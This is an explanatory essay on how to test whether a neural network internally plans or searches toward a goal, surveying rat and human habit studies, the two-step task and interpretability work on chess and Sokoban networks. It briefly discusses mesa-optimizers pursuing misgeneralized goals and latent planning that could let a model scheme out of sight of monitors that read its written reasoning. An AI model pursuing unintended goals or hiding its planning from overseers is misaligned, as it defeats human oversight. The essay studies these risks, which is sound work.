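# What evidence would show that a neural network is internally searching toward a goal

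## What internal search is and what has to be shown

A neural network searches internally when its computation produces candidate actions or outcomes, evaluates them against a goal and selects among them based on that evaluation. The rival explanation for the same good behaviour is that training stored suitable responses in the network, which then only has to match the situation to a response. Psychologists and neuroscientists have spent decades trying to distinguish these explanations in animals and people. Researchers began studying the problem in artificial networks more recently, mostly in networks that play chess, solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or write text.

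### One maze, three agents

Imagine three agents that each always walk the shortest route from the entrance of a maze to the cheese in one corner.

The habit agent has a stored move for each square, such as left on one and up on another. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because of past training, regardless of what the outcome is worth now. If the stored move for a square is "left", it stays "left" even after the cheese has gone mouldy.

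The forecast agent stores a prediction for each square of how often it will visit every other square if it continues from there (neuroscientists call such a table a successor representation). At each step it moves to the neighbouring square whose predicted visits would yield the most cheese.

The planner has a map of where each move leads. At the entrance, it traces several routes on the map, compares the ones that reach the cheese, and then takes the shortest.

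Reinforcement learning could produce all three. In this kind of training, nobody tells the learner which action was correct. It receives only a reward, or none, after it acts, and has to adjust its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*). The situation it faces is called the state (here, the square it stands on), and its rule for picking an action in each state is called its policy.

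The habit agent is model-free, meaning that it learned its moves directly from experience and never predicts what a move leads to. Other model-free learners store a value for each move, which is the reward they have learned to expect after it, and pick the move with the highest value. The planner is model-based, since it chooses with a learned model of what each action does. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model-based system is slower and uses more computation but can find good actions from a state it has never met, while a model-free system is fast but relies on earlier experience. The forecast agent falls between the two because it predicts, but from a summary that it built up during training.

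Planning means choosing the next action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible actions at the time of decision. A system can also consult a model during training and use the results to improve a policy that it later applies without further prediction. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, exclude this "background planning" from their account of planning, which is sensible because an agent that worked out its route last night and stored the moves is acting from habit when it follows them this morning. Kuperwajs and colleagues review evidence that mental simulation in people can happen at the moment of choice, when a reward is received, or during rest between trials.

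The two agents that rely on stored tables would do badly if every trial used a new maze. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* relies on this argument. Its participants never saw the same map twice, and both model-free values and successor representations would have needed a long learning phase on each map. The argument is weaker for artificial networks. A network can train on hundreds of thousands of mazes and learn heuristics that carry over to new ones, so success on an unseen maze rules out a stored table of squares but not a large set of heuristics.

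### Where in a network to look

A neural network consists of units joined by connections, with no labelled tables to inspect. Each unit multiplies the output of every unit that feeds it by the strength of the connection between them, adds up the results, and sends on a nonlinear function of the sum. The connection strengths are called weights, and training adjusts them. The units' outputs are called activations, and they change with the input. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output. In a recurrent network the connections form loops, so activations from one step feed into the next, and the network can continue a calculation it has not finished.

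A habit requires only weights that map a situation to a move, while search requires weights that encode a procedure and activations that represent the candidates for the current maze. Investigators try to detect those candidates.

The word "internal" excludes search that a language model writes out before it answers, and search done by hand-written code around a network, which many chess programs use. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside one such program, Leela Chess Zero, without the surrounding code. The network takes in a single board position and processes it in one forward pass, so anything it works out about that position must be computed within its 15 layers. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

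### Two definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that AI risk researchers usually refer to. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that gives each possibility a score. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and we cannot simply infer it from behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so, because its designer already did that. The habit agent is similar, since the training process searched through possible tables but the resulting agent does not search.

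Training can also produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process that produced it the base optimizer. Their examples at the time were systems with search built in, such as TreeQN, which runs a tree search over its internal representations of states to estimate the value of each action. They conjectured that a sufficiently expressive network could learn to do something similar without having search built in.

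Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that could apply to their Sokoban network, which came from model-free training and was not given an explicit model of the game. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and they say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition is less specific about mechanism, leaving open how the agent predicts consequences. They relate it to neuroscience by quoting Mattar and Lengyel's *Planning in the brain* (2022), which defines planning as selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes".

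The definitions overlap a good deal but differ in three ways, the most important of which concerns the goal. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective that the search uses. The three conditions of Bush and colleagues require evaluation but do not specify where the standard of evaluation resides, and avoiding or improving bad plans counts as evidence of it. Suppose the planner spreads activity outward from the entrance and backward from the cheese, and takes whichever route joins up first. It will favor short routes because they join up sooner, even though no number in it represents length. In a similar real case, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, call their Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer although its preference for short paths lies in the dynamics of the calculation. A strict reader of the 2019 definition could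 object that this part of the objective is not explicitly represented.

It seems better to treat this as two questions. The first is whether something in the network ranks candidates by how well they serve a goal, which search requires. The second is whether the goal is a separate component that an investigator could find, read and edit. Answering the second question would be very useful, but a network can search without such a component.

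The definitions also differ on how many candidates there must be. Searching through a space implies several. An agent could arguably meet the conditions of Bush and colleagues by drafting one plan, detecting a blocked corridor and repairing the draft. If the fault in the draft caused the repair, the repaired plan is a second candidate, and there is little reason not to call the process search. The case is weaker for a network that goes straight to one good plan and never revises it, because it produces only one candidate.

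Finally, the 2019 definition is broader than planning in Bush and colleagues' sense, which is internal search over what to do. The 2019 definition also covers a network that internally fits a line to a set of example points, which is optimization but doesn't involve future events or actions.

Look-ahead is a weaker notion than either. A network looks ahead if it represents later states or moves and uses them to make its present choice, even if it represents only one possible future.

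### Why the answer matters for AI risk

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A different objective, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, gives the same score on every training maze, so training does not distinguish between them. When the agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may reliably go to either the doors or the red objects.

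The second outcome is the worrying one, and search makes it worse. A habit agent in an unfamiliar maze mostly makes wrong moves, because it learned its moves in other mazes. A planner that scores routes by redness needs only a map and that score to reach the red object, even through corridors it has never walked and by a sequence of moves that no reward ever reinforced. It can therefore competently pursue a goal nobody intended in a new maze. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that a network that optimizes without anyone having intended it to may take extreme actions, outside its intended behaviour, to raise its score.

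Internal planning also raises a concern about oversight, because monitors that read a language model's written reasoning can only catch plans that appear there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give this as a reason to study planning that a model never puts into words, since such planning could let a model scheme without alerting anyone.

The step from "this network searches" to "this network pursues a coherent goal" is an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Finding that a network does not search would therefore rule out only one route by which a wrong goal could carry over into new situations, and would not show that the network is safe.

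### The five parts of the claim

The statement that a network searches toward a goal contains five claims, and each can be false while others are true. The first is that the network represents the future, as in Bush and colleagues' account of plans. The second is that it considers alternatives, which correspond to Hubinger and colleagues' search space. The third is that it evaluates them, which both definitions require. The fourth is that this process affects its actions, which is Bush and colleagues' third condition. The fifth follows from the other four. If an agent works out consequences and scores them when it decides, then changing the goal or the consequences should change the decision.

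| Part of the claim | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The network represents the future | Its activations carry no information about later states or moves beyond what anyone could read directly from the input |
| It considers alternatives | Only the option it finally takes ever appears, even where a rival is almost as good |
| It evaluates the alternatives against a goal | Candidates survive or fade regardless of how well they serve the goal, so that a blocked route stays as strong as an open one |
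| The result of the evaluation drives the action | An experimenter reverses the ranking inside the network and the choice stays the same |
| The choice adapts when the goal or the world changes | The change is plain in the input, and the network goes on as before until someone retrains it |

One failed attempt does not refute the first part, because the investigator may have looked for the wrong thing. Investigators usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. On the Sokoban network, probes for the action it would take a given number of steps later did only modestly better than the same probes applied to the bare board. Probes for what would happen on each square did far better, which showed that the network did carry information about the future, organised by location on the board.

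The fourth part can fail even when a network looks ahead correctly, because other computations in the network can determine its output instead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies chess positions in which, according to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

The fifth part is easy to misjudge because a network can adapt without any change to its weights and still not be planning. Botvinick and colleagues describe recurrent networks that, after training on a long series of related tasks, learn new ones by trial and error within their activations alone. Such a network will eventually stop walking into a new wall, just as a planner would. The first choice after the change is therefore the informative one, because the network has not yet been able to learn from the result.

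Good performance on its own establishes none of the five. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* lists other things that can produce behaviour that looks like planning in an animal: model-free learning, repetition of earlier choices, and strategies based on working memory or on inferring which situation one is in. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) makes the corresponding point about language models that play four-in-a-row, where a benchmark shows whether a model succeeds but not what kind of planning algorithm its decisions rely on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts evidence about machine cognition into behavioural, representational (what the activations encode) and mechanistic (whether the network causally uses that information). It rates mechanistic evidence as strongest but finds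 that behavioural evidence dominates for every capability it surveys.

Showing that a network represents the future establishes only the first part. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of its future outputs from its activations, but nobody would say that it plans. They add that probes are known to pick up information that a network never uses. They therefore require the representation of a later word to cause the model to produce that word and to shape the words leading up to it.

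A network may use a represented future to choose its move without searching. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents later moves of the best line of play and that its choice depends on them. They used puzzles with a single winning first move and followed only the optimal line from it. Their result is good evidence of look-ahead and bears on the first and fourth parts, but to show search they would also have needed to find a rejected line.

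### Search that does not go path by path

Search is usually pictured as a tree. Each choice point branches, and the searcher follows one branch, backs up and tries another. The tree can be too large to search in full. As Kuperwajs and colleagues note, N decisions with K options each give K<sup>N</sup> sequences, so a maze with ten junctions and three exits at each has 59,049. Brains seem to cope by searching only a small part of the tree. Mattar and Lengyel concluded from their review that neural data fit focused, serial planning of limited depth, though they judged the data insufficient to settle finer questions about the algorithm.

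The five parts do not require that order of work, and there are now worked-out alternatives. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025), Kris Jensen and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex fills in all the steps of a plan together, much as the visual system fills in the hidden part of an object. In their theory, different groups of neurons represent different future steps. Groups that belong to the same future excite each other, groups from incompatible futures inhibit each other, and the activity settles into a route that fits both the present position and the goal. Recurrent networks that the team trained on planning tasks arrived at the same solution, but the theory had not yet been tested in a real brain. In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026) start from recordings in which several elements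 of a sequence are active at once, and reproduce them with a model that infers actions from sensory evidence and goals.

Holding several plans at once is relevant to whether a network considers alternatives, but holding several steps of one plan at once is not. Bush and colleagues report something closer to holding several plans in Sokoban, where the network appears to extend many parts of its plan in parallel, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

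In a network that settles into an answer, the alternatives are partial patterns that are briefly active at the same time, and the network evaluates them through competition between the patterns. An investigator who looks only for paths that become active one after another could miss this kind of search. Evidence for it would be a losing route that was active before it lost, and a demonstration that moving the goal changes which route loses. If the activity goes directly to a single answer and no rival ever appears, the network may be very good at choosing the right direction, but it has not been shown to search.

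## Changing the goal or the effect of an action

The result of a search should change when the goal moves or a corridor closes, whether the search goes path by path or settles on a whole route at once. An investigator can test this without looking inside the system, by making such a change and observing the next choice. Psychologists have done this with rats since about 1930, and their experience shows that the test can easily mislead.

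### Tolman's mazes

Psychology in the first half of the twentieth century was based on stimulus-response theories. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that, in these theories, learning strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, much as a telephone switchboard connects incoming calls to outgoing lines. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this account was too simple and believed that rats in a maze also learn where things are.

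In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of T-junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day and steadily improved. Another never found food and improved little. A third group found nothing for ten days, then found food on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that from day 12 this group performed as well as the group fed every day. *Tell me why* adds that it even became faster. Psychologists call this latent learning. The rats had learned the layout without food but did not show it until they had a reason to use it.

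A single rewarded run could hardly have strengthened the correct turns as much as eleven had, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that rats learn only the moves that reward reinforces. It is weaker evidence about how rats choose each move, because the forecast agent from the previous section could have spent ten days learning where each square leads and would then only need to add the food to its forecasts.

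Tolman and Honzik also built a maze with a short, a middle and a long route to the food. The short and middle routes shared their last stretch. The rats learned to prefer the short route, and to take the middle one when a block closed the early part of the short one. Then the experimenters moved the block to the shared stretch. A rat following only its learned order of preference should have backed out of the short route and tried the middle one, which the same block closed. Most of the rats took the long route instead, and Tolman and Honzik credited them with "insight".

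*Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated rat that can learn this task. As it explores, its network learns which places connect to which. To choose a route, the network sends a signal backward from the goal through these connections. The signal weakens at every step, so it arrives strongest along the shortest route, and the simulated rat takes the action with the strongest signal. The model shows that a fairly simple spreading process is enough for detours, but not that real rats use one.

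The result from Tolman's most famous maze has usually failed to replicate. In 1946 he, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and offered 18 new ones arranged in a fan. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, compared with about 8% expected by chance. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews this study and the 12 published replications, which together describe 47 experiments. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they favoured paths next to the original one, and in 26% they showed no preference.

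Some of the successes also have simpler explanations. People in virtual versions of the maze often headed for the light that marked the goal, and an animal could find the direction of the food by adding up its own movements during training. The scoring in the original study is also a problem, because Tolman's team counted a choice only when a rat ran to the end of a path, which took three and a half minutes on average. By then every rat had circled the platform and tried more than one path, so it had had plenty of time to learn from the new maze, and theählte choice was not its first reaction to the change. Repeating the trial adds to this problem, since *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* lists many studies in which animals got better at detours with practice.

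### Making the reward worthless

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson ran an outcome devaluation test with a single lever. Hungry rats first learned to press the lever for one kind of food, and also received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then took the rats away from the lever and made them ill after they ate one of the two foods, so that they came to dislike it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it produced no food. The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the others.

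No rat had ever pressed the lever and then received food it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine the fact that the lever gives this food with the separately learned fact that the food is now bad. A habit agent cannot do that, because it has stored only the tendency to press.

This reasoning holds only if the experimenters withhold the food during the test. If the lever still worked, a few presses would bring the rat food it now disliked, and a model-free learner would then lower its value for pressing. The habit agent and the planner would both press less, and the experimenters could no longer tell them apart by press rate. Any rat also presses less when the lever stops delivering food, but Adams and Dickinson could allow for this because the rats that disliked the free food were also tested with a lever that gave no food.

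Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) used similar controls with people in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. In one experiment, 90 participants earned gold and silver coins in a computer game in which each choice cost one cent. The researchers then announced that the container for one type of coin was full, so further coins of that type were worth nothing. During the test, participants could not see what their choices earned. They had already played four trials without this feedback before the announcement, so that the effect of losing feedback could be separated from the effect of the coins losing value. The researchers also gave participants four seconds to grab coins from a display, to check that they no longer wanted the worthless type.

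Another version gives each animal two actions. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes rats that press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenters let a rat eat one of these until it is full, then offer it both the lever and the chain, with neither producing a reward. A rat that was only tired would do less of both. If the rat mainly gives up the action that earned the food it is full of, it must have some record of which action earns which reward.

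Passing this test is only modest evidence of planning, because it takes just one step of prediction, from the lever to the food, and a check of what the food is worth now. The rat need not have compared routes or predicted anything beyond the food. The forecast agent can also pass, although it has more trouble when the effects of actions change than when the value of a reward does, as a later section explains.

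### Making the action useless

Contingency degradation leaves the reward as attractive as before and changes what the action does. After training, the experimenters also give the animal food when it has not acted, so that acting matters less or not at all. The usual measure is

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action).

If ΔP is zero, the action doesn't affect the animal's chance of reward, and if it is negative, the animal is more likely to be rewarded if it waits. Mannella and colleagues report that animals typically respond less after ΔP falls to zero or below, which suggests that they keep track of what their action achieves.

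Unlike devaluation, this test usually lets the animal learn during testing, because it discovers the new arrangement by experiencing it while rewards still arrive. A model-free learner that stores separate values for pressing and waiting will gradually stop pressing once waiting brings more reward, without predicting anything. A drop in pressing is therefore weaker evidence here than in a devaluation test, and the speed of the drop matters.

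Either test can give different results at different stages of training. Animals that are overtrained, meaning they have repeated an action very many times in constant conditions, tend to stop adjusting it when the outcome loses its value. The standard explanation is that control passes from a goal-directed system to a habit system. If this is right, lever presses that look the same can come from different computations at different stages of training.

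### When a lack of change looks like a habit

Researchers have had great trouble reproducing the overtraining effect in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that participants with three days of training kept working for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those with one day of training cut back. Three later studies did not find this difference. In two of them, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues found that most participants in both groups kept responding, and suggested that one day had been enough to form a habit.

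In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that many of these participants still wanted the snack. People who feel full know that nobody will make them eat the snacks they earn, and they may want them for later. The researchers therefore used pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. They trained 55 people for one day and 52 for three days, then told them that one of the two treasures would now reduce their earnings. No treasure appeared during the test.

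This time 71 of the 107 participants clearly cut back on the costly treasure, and most of the other 36 cut back somewhat. Longer training did not make behavior more habitual. Of the 52 people who trained for three days, 40 clearly cut back, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one day.

Participants who still rated the costly treasure as fairly pleasant also changed their behaviour less (a rank correlation of 0.32). The team reanalysed the two snack studies and found similar but weaker correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between the change in people's liking for the food and the change in their behaviour. These modest correlations leave most of the variation between people unexplained. The new experiment also lacked a group that worked for snacks, so part of the difference from the older studies could come from using money or from the blunt announcement. Still, it is hard to argue that people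 form strong habits in one day if most of them drop the action once it costs them money.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found a problem with the scoring. Some participants were labelled insensitive even though they never pressed for the costly treasure during the test. The score measured how much their pressing changed, and they had pressed so little during training that it could hardly decrease.

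Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the effect of the action instead. During training, pressing a key when a shape appeared on the screen brought coins with probability 0.6, and waiting brought none, so ΔP (the probability of coins after pressing minus the probability after waiting) was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought coins with probability 0.6, but waiting now brought them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Over three days, each person practised with one shape four times as much as with another.

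In the first experiment, with 50 people, the press rate fell from about 0.9 per second to 0.36 for the less practised shape and 0.38 for the overtrained one. Two further experiments, the larger with 147 people, also showed no overtraining effect. Some people kept pressing, but they tended to be those who still believed that pressing produced the coins. They were pursuing the reward with an outdated idea of how to get it, rather than responding out of habit.

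Molinero and colleagues doubt that their test is sensitive enough to detect habits that may have formed over three days of practice. They cite experiments by Hardwick and colleagues, who trained people on one set of key assignments and then switched some of the assignments. After long practice, people often pressed the old key when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. People can apparently override a habit when they have time to think, so a self-paced test can miss it. A weak devaluation can cause the opposite error, suggesting a habit where there is none.

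Both errors are possible because researchers often infer habit from a null result. They compare responses for a valued and a devalued outcome, and if they find no difference, they conclude that the action is habitual. Gillan and colleagues point out that this result cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control. The subject may also have missed the change, forgotten which action earned which outcome, or still wanted the devalued outcome. To support a claim of habit, an experimenter has to rule out these explanations for each individual, because a group average can hide people for whom the devaluation failed.

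*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design that deals with much of this. Mice pressed a lever for a drink flavoured with chocolate or vanilla. After initial training, one group spent two days on a schedule where rewards came at irregular intervals, and the other spent seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink one flavour freely for 45 minutes. On one test day this was the flavour it had earned by pressing the lever, and on the other it was the alternative. The researchers then measured how much the mouse pressed during ten minutes without rewards. Because it had drunk its fill on both days, general fullness could not explain a difference between them. Tests on a separate group confirmed that mice could tell the flavours apart.

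The mice with little training pressed less when they had already had their fill of the flavour the lever delivered. The overtrained mice pressed about equally on both days. The same procedure had worked in the first group, and the difference between the groups was large, so the argument does not depend on the null result alone. The overtrained mice also did worse in an omission test, where the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless a press restarted the clock. They kept pressing and so received fewer drinks.

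The team then used a drug to silence the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habits, in mice carrying a receptor for the drug. Overtrained mice with the receptor now pressed less for the devalued flavour, while overtrained control mice that got the drug but lacked the receptor did not. Silencing a brain region cannot have taught the mice which flavour the lever produced or that they were full of it, so they must have known both already. It is therefore unlikely that the overtrained controls kept pressing out of ignorance. This is much better evidence for a habit than the lack of a difference by itself, although we learn little from it about how far ahead the flexible mice were looking.

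### The same test on a trained network

Learning during a test is easier to control in a network than in a rat. Withholding reward only limits what a rat can learn, whereas freezing a network's weights stops all learning through weight changes. A recurrent network can still learn within its activations, so the experimenter needs to reset them to their starting values before each test and count only the first choice that the changed goal or effect should affect, made before any feedback.

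A rat learns that a food is bad by eating it, but a network with frozen weights cannot store such an experience in them. The experimenter therefore normally has to put the change into the input, for example by drawing the cheese in another corner or a wall across a corridor. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the network may have seen many similar inputs in training and learned a suitable response to each.

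Suppose a network was trained in one maze with the cheese in any of the four corners. It could store a complete table of moves for each corner and use the position of the cheese to select one. If the experimenter then moved the cheese from a left corner to a right one, the network would turn right at once, even with frozen weights and no feedback. This would look goal-directed, but the network would only have switched tables, without computing where any move leads.

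Such tables need not be very large. A maze of 100 squares with the cheese on any of them requires about 10,000 stored moves. If one extra wall can stand in any of the 180 places between neighbouring squares, the number rises to about 1.8 million, and with two extra walls to about 161 million. A network could compress much of this, because most walls do not affect most moves. For this reason, the test must use combinations of goal and situation that were absent from training, and some of those combinations are more informative than others.

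| Change, with weights frozen | One stored policy per goal | Planner that registers the change |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves to a corner used in training | Switches policy and succeeds | Succeeds |
| The cheese moves to a square never used as a goal | May head for a similar trained goal | Succeeds |
| A new wall closes the usual route to a trained goal | Walks up to the wall | Turns off before reaching it |
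| A trained goal and a trained wall appear together for the first time | Succeeds only if the policy for that goal happens to avoid the wall | Succeeds |

The best tests are cases where the stored response and the plan give different first moves. Tolman and Honzik's block in the shared stretch was such a case, because the rats had learned to prefer the middle route when the long one was now correct. In a network's maze, the new wall should be far from the junction where it changes the correct turn, so that a simple rule such as "avoid nearby walls" does not help. The experimenter also needs a comparison where an equally unfamiliar wall leaves the best route open. If the network changes its first move just as often there, it is reacting to the wall's novelty.

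If the network succeeds in many such cases, it probably doesn't store a separate policy for each one, which supports the fifth part of the claim. A general heuristic could still handle the new cases, so the experimenter should also test changes that known heuristics would get wrong.

Failure is no easier to interpret in a network than in people. A network that walks up to a new wall may be following a stored route, or it may not have detected the wall because it had never encountered one in that place. Researchers can check this by putting the same wall directly in front of the network and seeing whether it goes around, much as Gillan and colleagues checked whether people still grabbed the worthless coins. They should also repeat the whole test on copies saved at different stages of training. Animals can become more habitual with overtraining, which is a reason to check whether networks change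 with practice, but not to expect that they will change in the same way.

Some networks have no goal that an experimenter can change through the input. Leela's chess network was trained only to win, and no board position can specify a different goal, such as losing its queen. A network like this might search very well toward its one goal and still not respond to attempts to give it another. The experimenter has to change the position instead, so that a familiar good move leads to a bad result several moves later.

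## The two-step task and habits that look like planning

A devaluation test yields only a few informative choices per subject. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which yields hundreds. Each trial slightly changes what one outcome seems to be worth, and the next choice shows whether the subject has worked out which action now leads to the better outcome. The task became the dominant way to separate model-based from model-free choice in people. It is also a warning for anyone who tests networks, because critics have since found that an agent can pass it by habit or fail it despite planning.

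### One trial in numbers

Seventeen people each played 201 trials. On every trial they first chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to one screen, say a green one, on 70% of trials and to a blue one on the other 30%. Option B did the reverse. The 70% transitions are called common and the 30% transitions rare. Each screen then offered two more options that could pay money. Daw and colleagues kept the transition probabilities fixed but let the four reward probabilities drift slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

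Suppose someone chooses A, the rare transition brings up the blue screen, and the option they pick there is rewarded. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed A. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is more likely to lead back to the blue screen.

To put numbers on this, let every value start at 0.5 and count a reward as 1 and no reward as 0. A learning rate of 0.5 means that each result moves a value halfway toward itself. The model-free value of A becomes

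0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

while B stays at 0.5, so the agent stays with A. The model-based agent makes the same update to the option on the blue screen, which is now worth 0.75. It then works out what each first choice is worth from where it leads:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It therefore switches to B. The table gives the same calculation for all four kinds of trial, simplified to one option per screen.

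| What happened after choosing A | Model-free values (A, B) | Next choice | Model-based values (A, B) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

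The model-free agent repeats its choice after a reward and switches after no reward, whatever the transition. The model-based agent does the same after a common transition but the opposite after a rare one. Researchers look for this interaction between reward and transition as the signature of planning in the task.

The participants showed both patterns. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the interaction was also clear. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two sets of values, and the median participant gave 39% of the weight to the model-based ones. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had expected to follow model-free learning alone, also reflected a mixture, one that matched each person's choices.

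### Planning that does not pay

Planning brings almost no extra reward in this task. Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated it in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). A model-free agent won on 55.8% of trials, a model-based agent on 55.7%, and an agent that chose at random on 50%. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Kool, Cushman and Gershman simulated agents with many learning rates and degrees of randomness, and found that more planning did not increase reward for any of them.

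Five features of the two-step task weaken the link between planning and reward. The reward probabilities are too similar, differing by only about one sixth on average. They also drift so slowly that a model-free learner can track them. Rare transitions send the planner to the wrong screen on 30% of trials. Much of the reward depends on the choice at the second screen, where planners and model-free learners behave identically. Finally, a single win or loss is weak evidence of how good an option is. Correcting any one of these made little difference, but correcting all five strengthened the link about 230-fold.

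Planning takes effort and brings little benefit in the original two-step task, so people who can plan have little reason to do it. A missing signature of planning is therefore weak evidence that someone can't plan. Kool and colleagues designed a version in which planning earns more points. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and each planet gives between −4 and +5 points. A planner that finds the red planet rewarding will choose the red-planet ship from either pair, while a simple model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. Of the 406 people recruited, 199 played this version and 207 the original, and those who played the new version relied more on model-based control. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the strategy people use depends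 on the demands of the environment.

The spaceship task also has drawbacks. A simple count of repeated choices no longer separates the strategies well, so researchers have to estimate the weight on planning by fitting a model to each person's choices. When Kool and colleagues tried this on simulated players, the estimates correlated 0.68 with the true weights, which is good enough for comparing groups but rather imprecise for judging an individual. The ships' destinations also never change, so a player could store the rule "when the red planet is giving high rewards, take one of these two ships" and apply it without predicting anything.

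### Habits with a richer view of the situation

Akam and colleagues studied the limits of stored rules of this sort. Because animals tend to give up on a difficult strategy that brings no extra reward, they simplified the task in a way that makes planning worthwhile. They raised the probability of the common transition to 80% and offered one option per screen. One screen gives a reward on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, a model-based agent gets a reward on 64.9% of trials and a model-free agent on 59.4%.

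The changes also made a purely model-free agent show the interaction, even though it ignored the transitions, because of a statistical artefact. When such an agent strongly prefers an option, that option is usually the correct one, because earlier rewards produced the preference. Correct choices more often lead to a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. These two kinds of trial therefore tend to occur when the agent already has a strong preference and would repeat its choice anyway.

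The artefact disappeared when the analysis included a term for whether the choice was correct. It was tiny in the original task, so it casts little doubt on the human studies that used that task. But *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) found that even fairly small design changes can make model-free agents produce the interaction, so anyone who adapts the task should first simulate such agents on the new version.

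The other problem is harder to correct. Akam and colleagues built an agent that, like the habit agent from the maze, stores a response for each situation, but it treats the result of the last trial as part of the situation. It stores one response for each of the four possible results. It chooses A after a reward on the green screen or no reward on the blue screen, and B after a reward on the blue screen or no reward on the green screen. These are the model-based choices in the table above, but the agent learned them by model-free reinforcement and predicts nothing when it chooses.

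An investigator can distinguish this agent from a planner by checking how earlier trials affect its choices. Only the last trial affects this agent's choice, whereas the influence of earlier trials on a planner fades gradually. But Akam and colleagues also describe a "latent-state" agent that looks like a planner on this check. After every result, it updates its estimate of which screen is currently the good one, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if green is probably good and B if blue is. It earns about as much as the planner and makes very similar choices. Akam and colleagues could tell the two agents apart by fitting both models to the choices, but their simulated sessions were 10,000 trials long, while a person typically plays about 200.

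Few of the five parts of the claim that a network searches are true of the latent-state agent. It represents a hidden fact about the present (which screen is good) but nothing about the future, and it doesn't consider or evaluate alternatives when it chooses. It still adapts quickly when the rewards move.

A habit can look like planning in the two-step task because a subject meets a rewarded rare transition many times and can learn the right response to it. Adams and Dickinson's rats could not have learned this way, because they had never had to choose after a food turned bad. Akam and colleagues think such learning is unlikely in most human studies, where participants know the task's structure in advance and play few trials, but plausible for animals that train for months.

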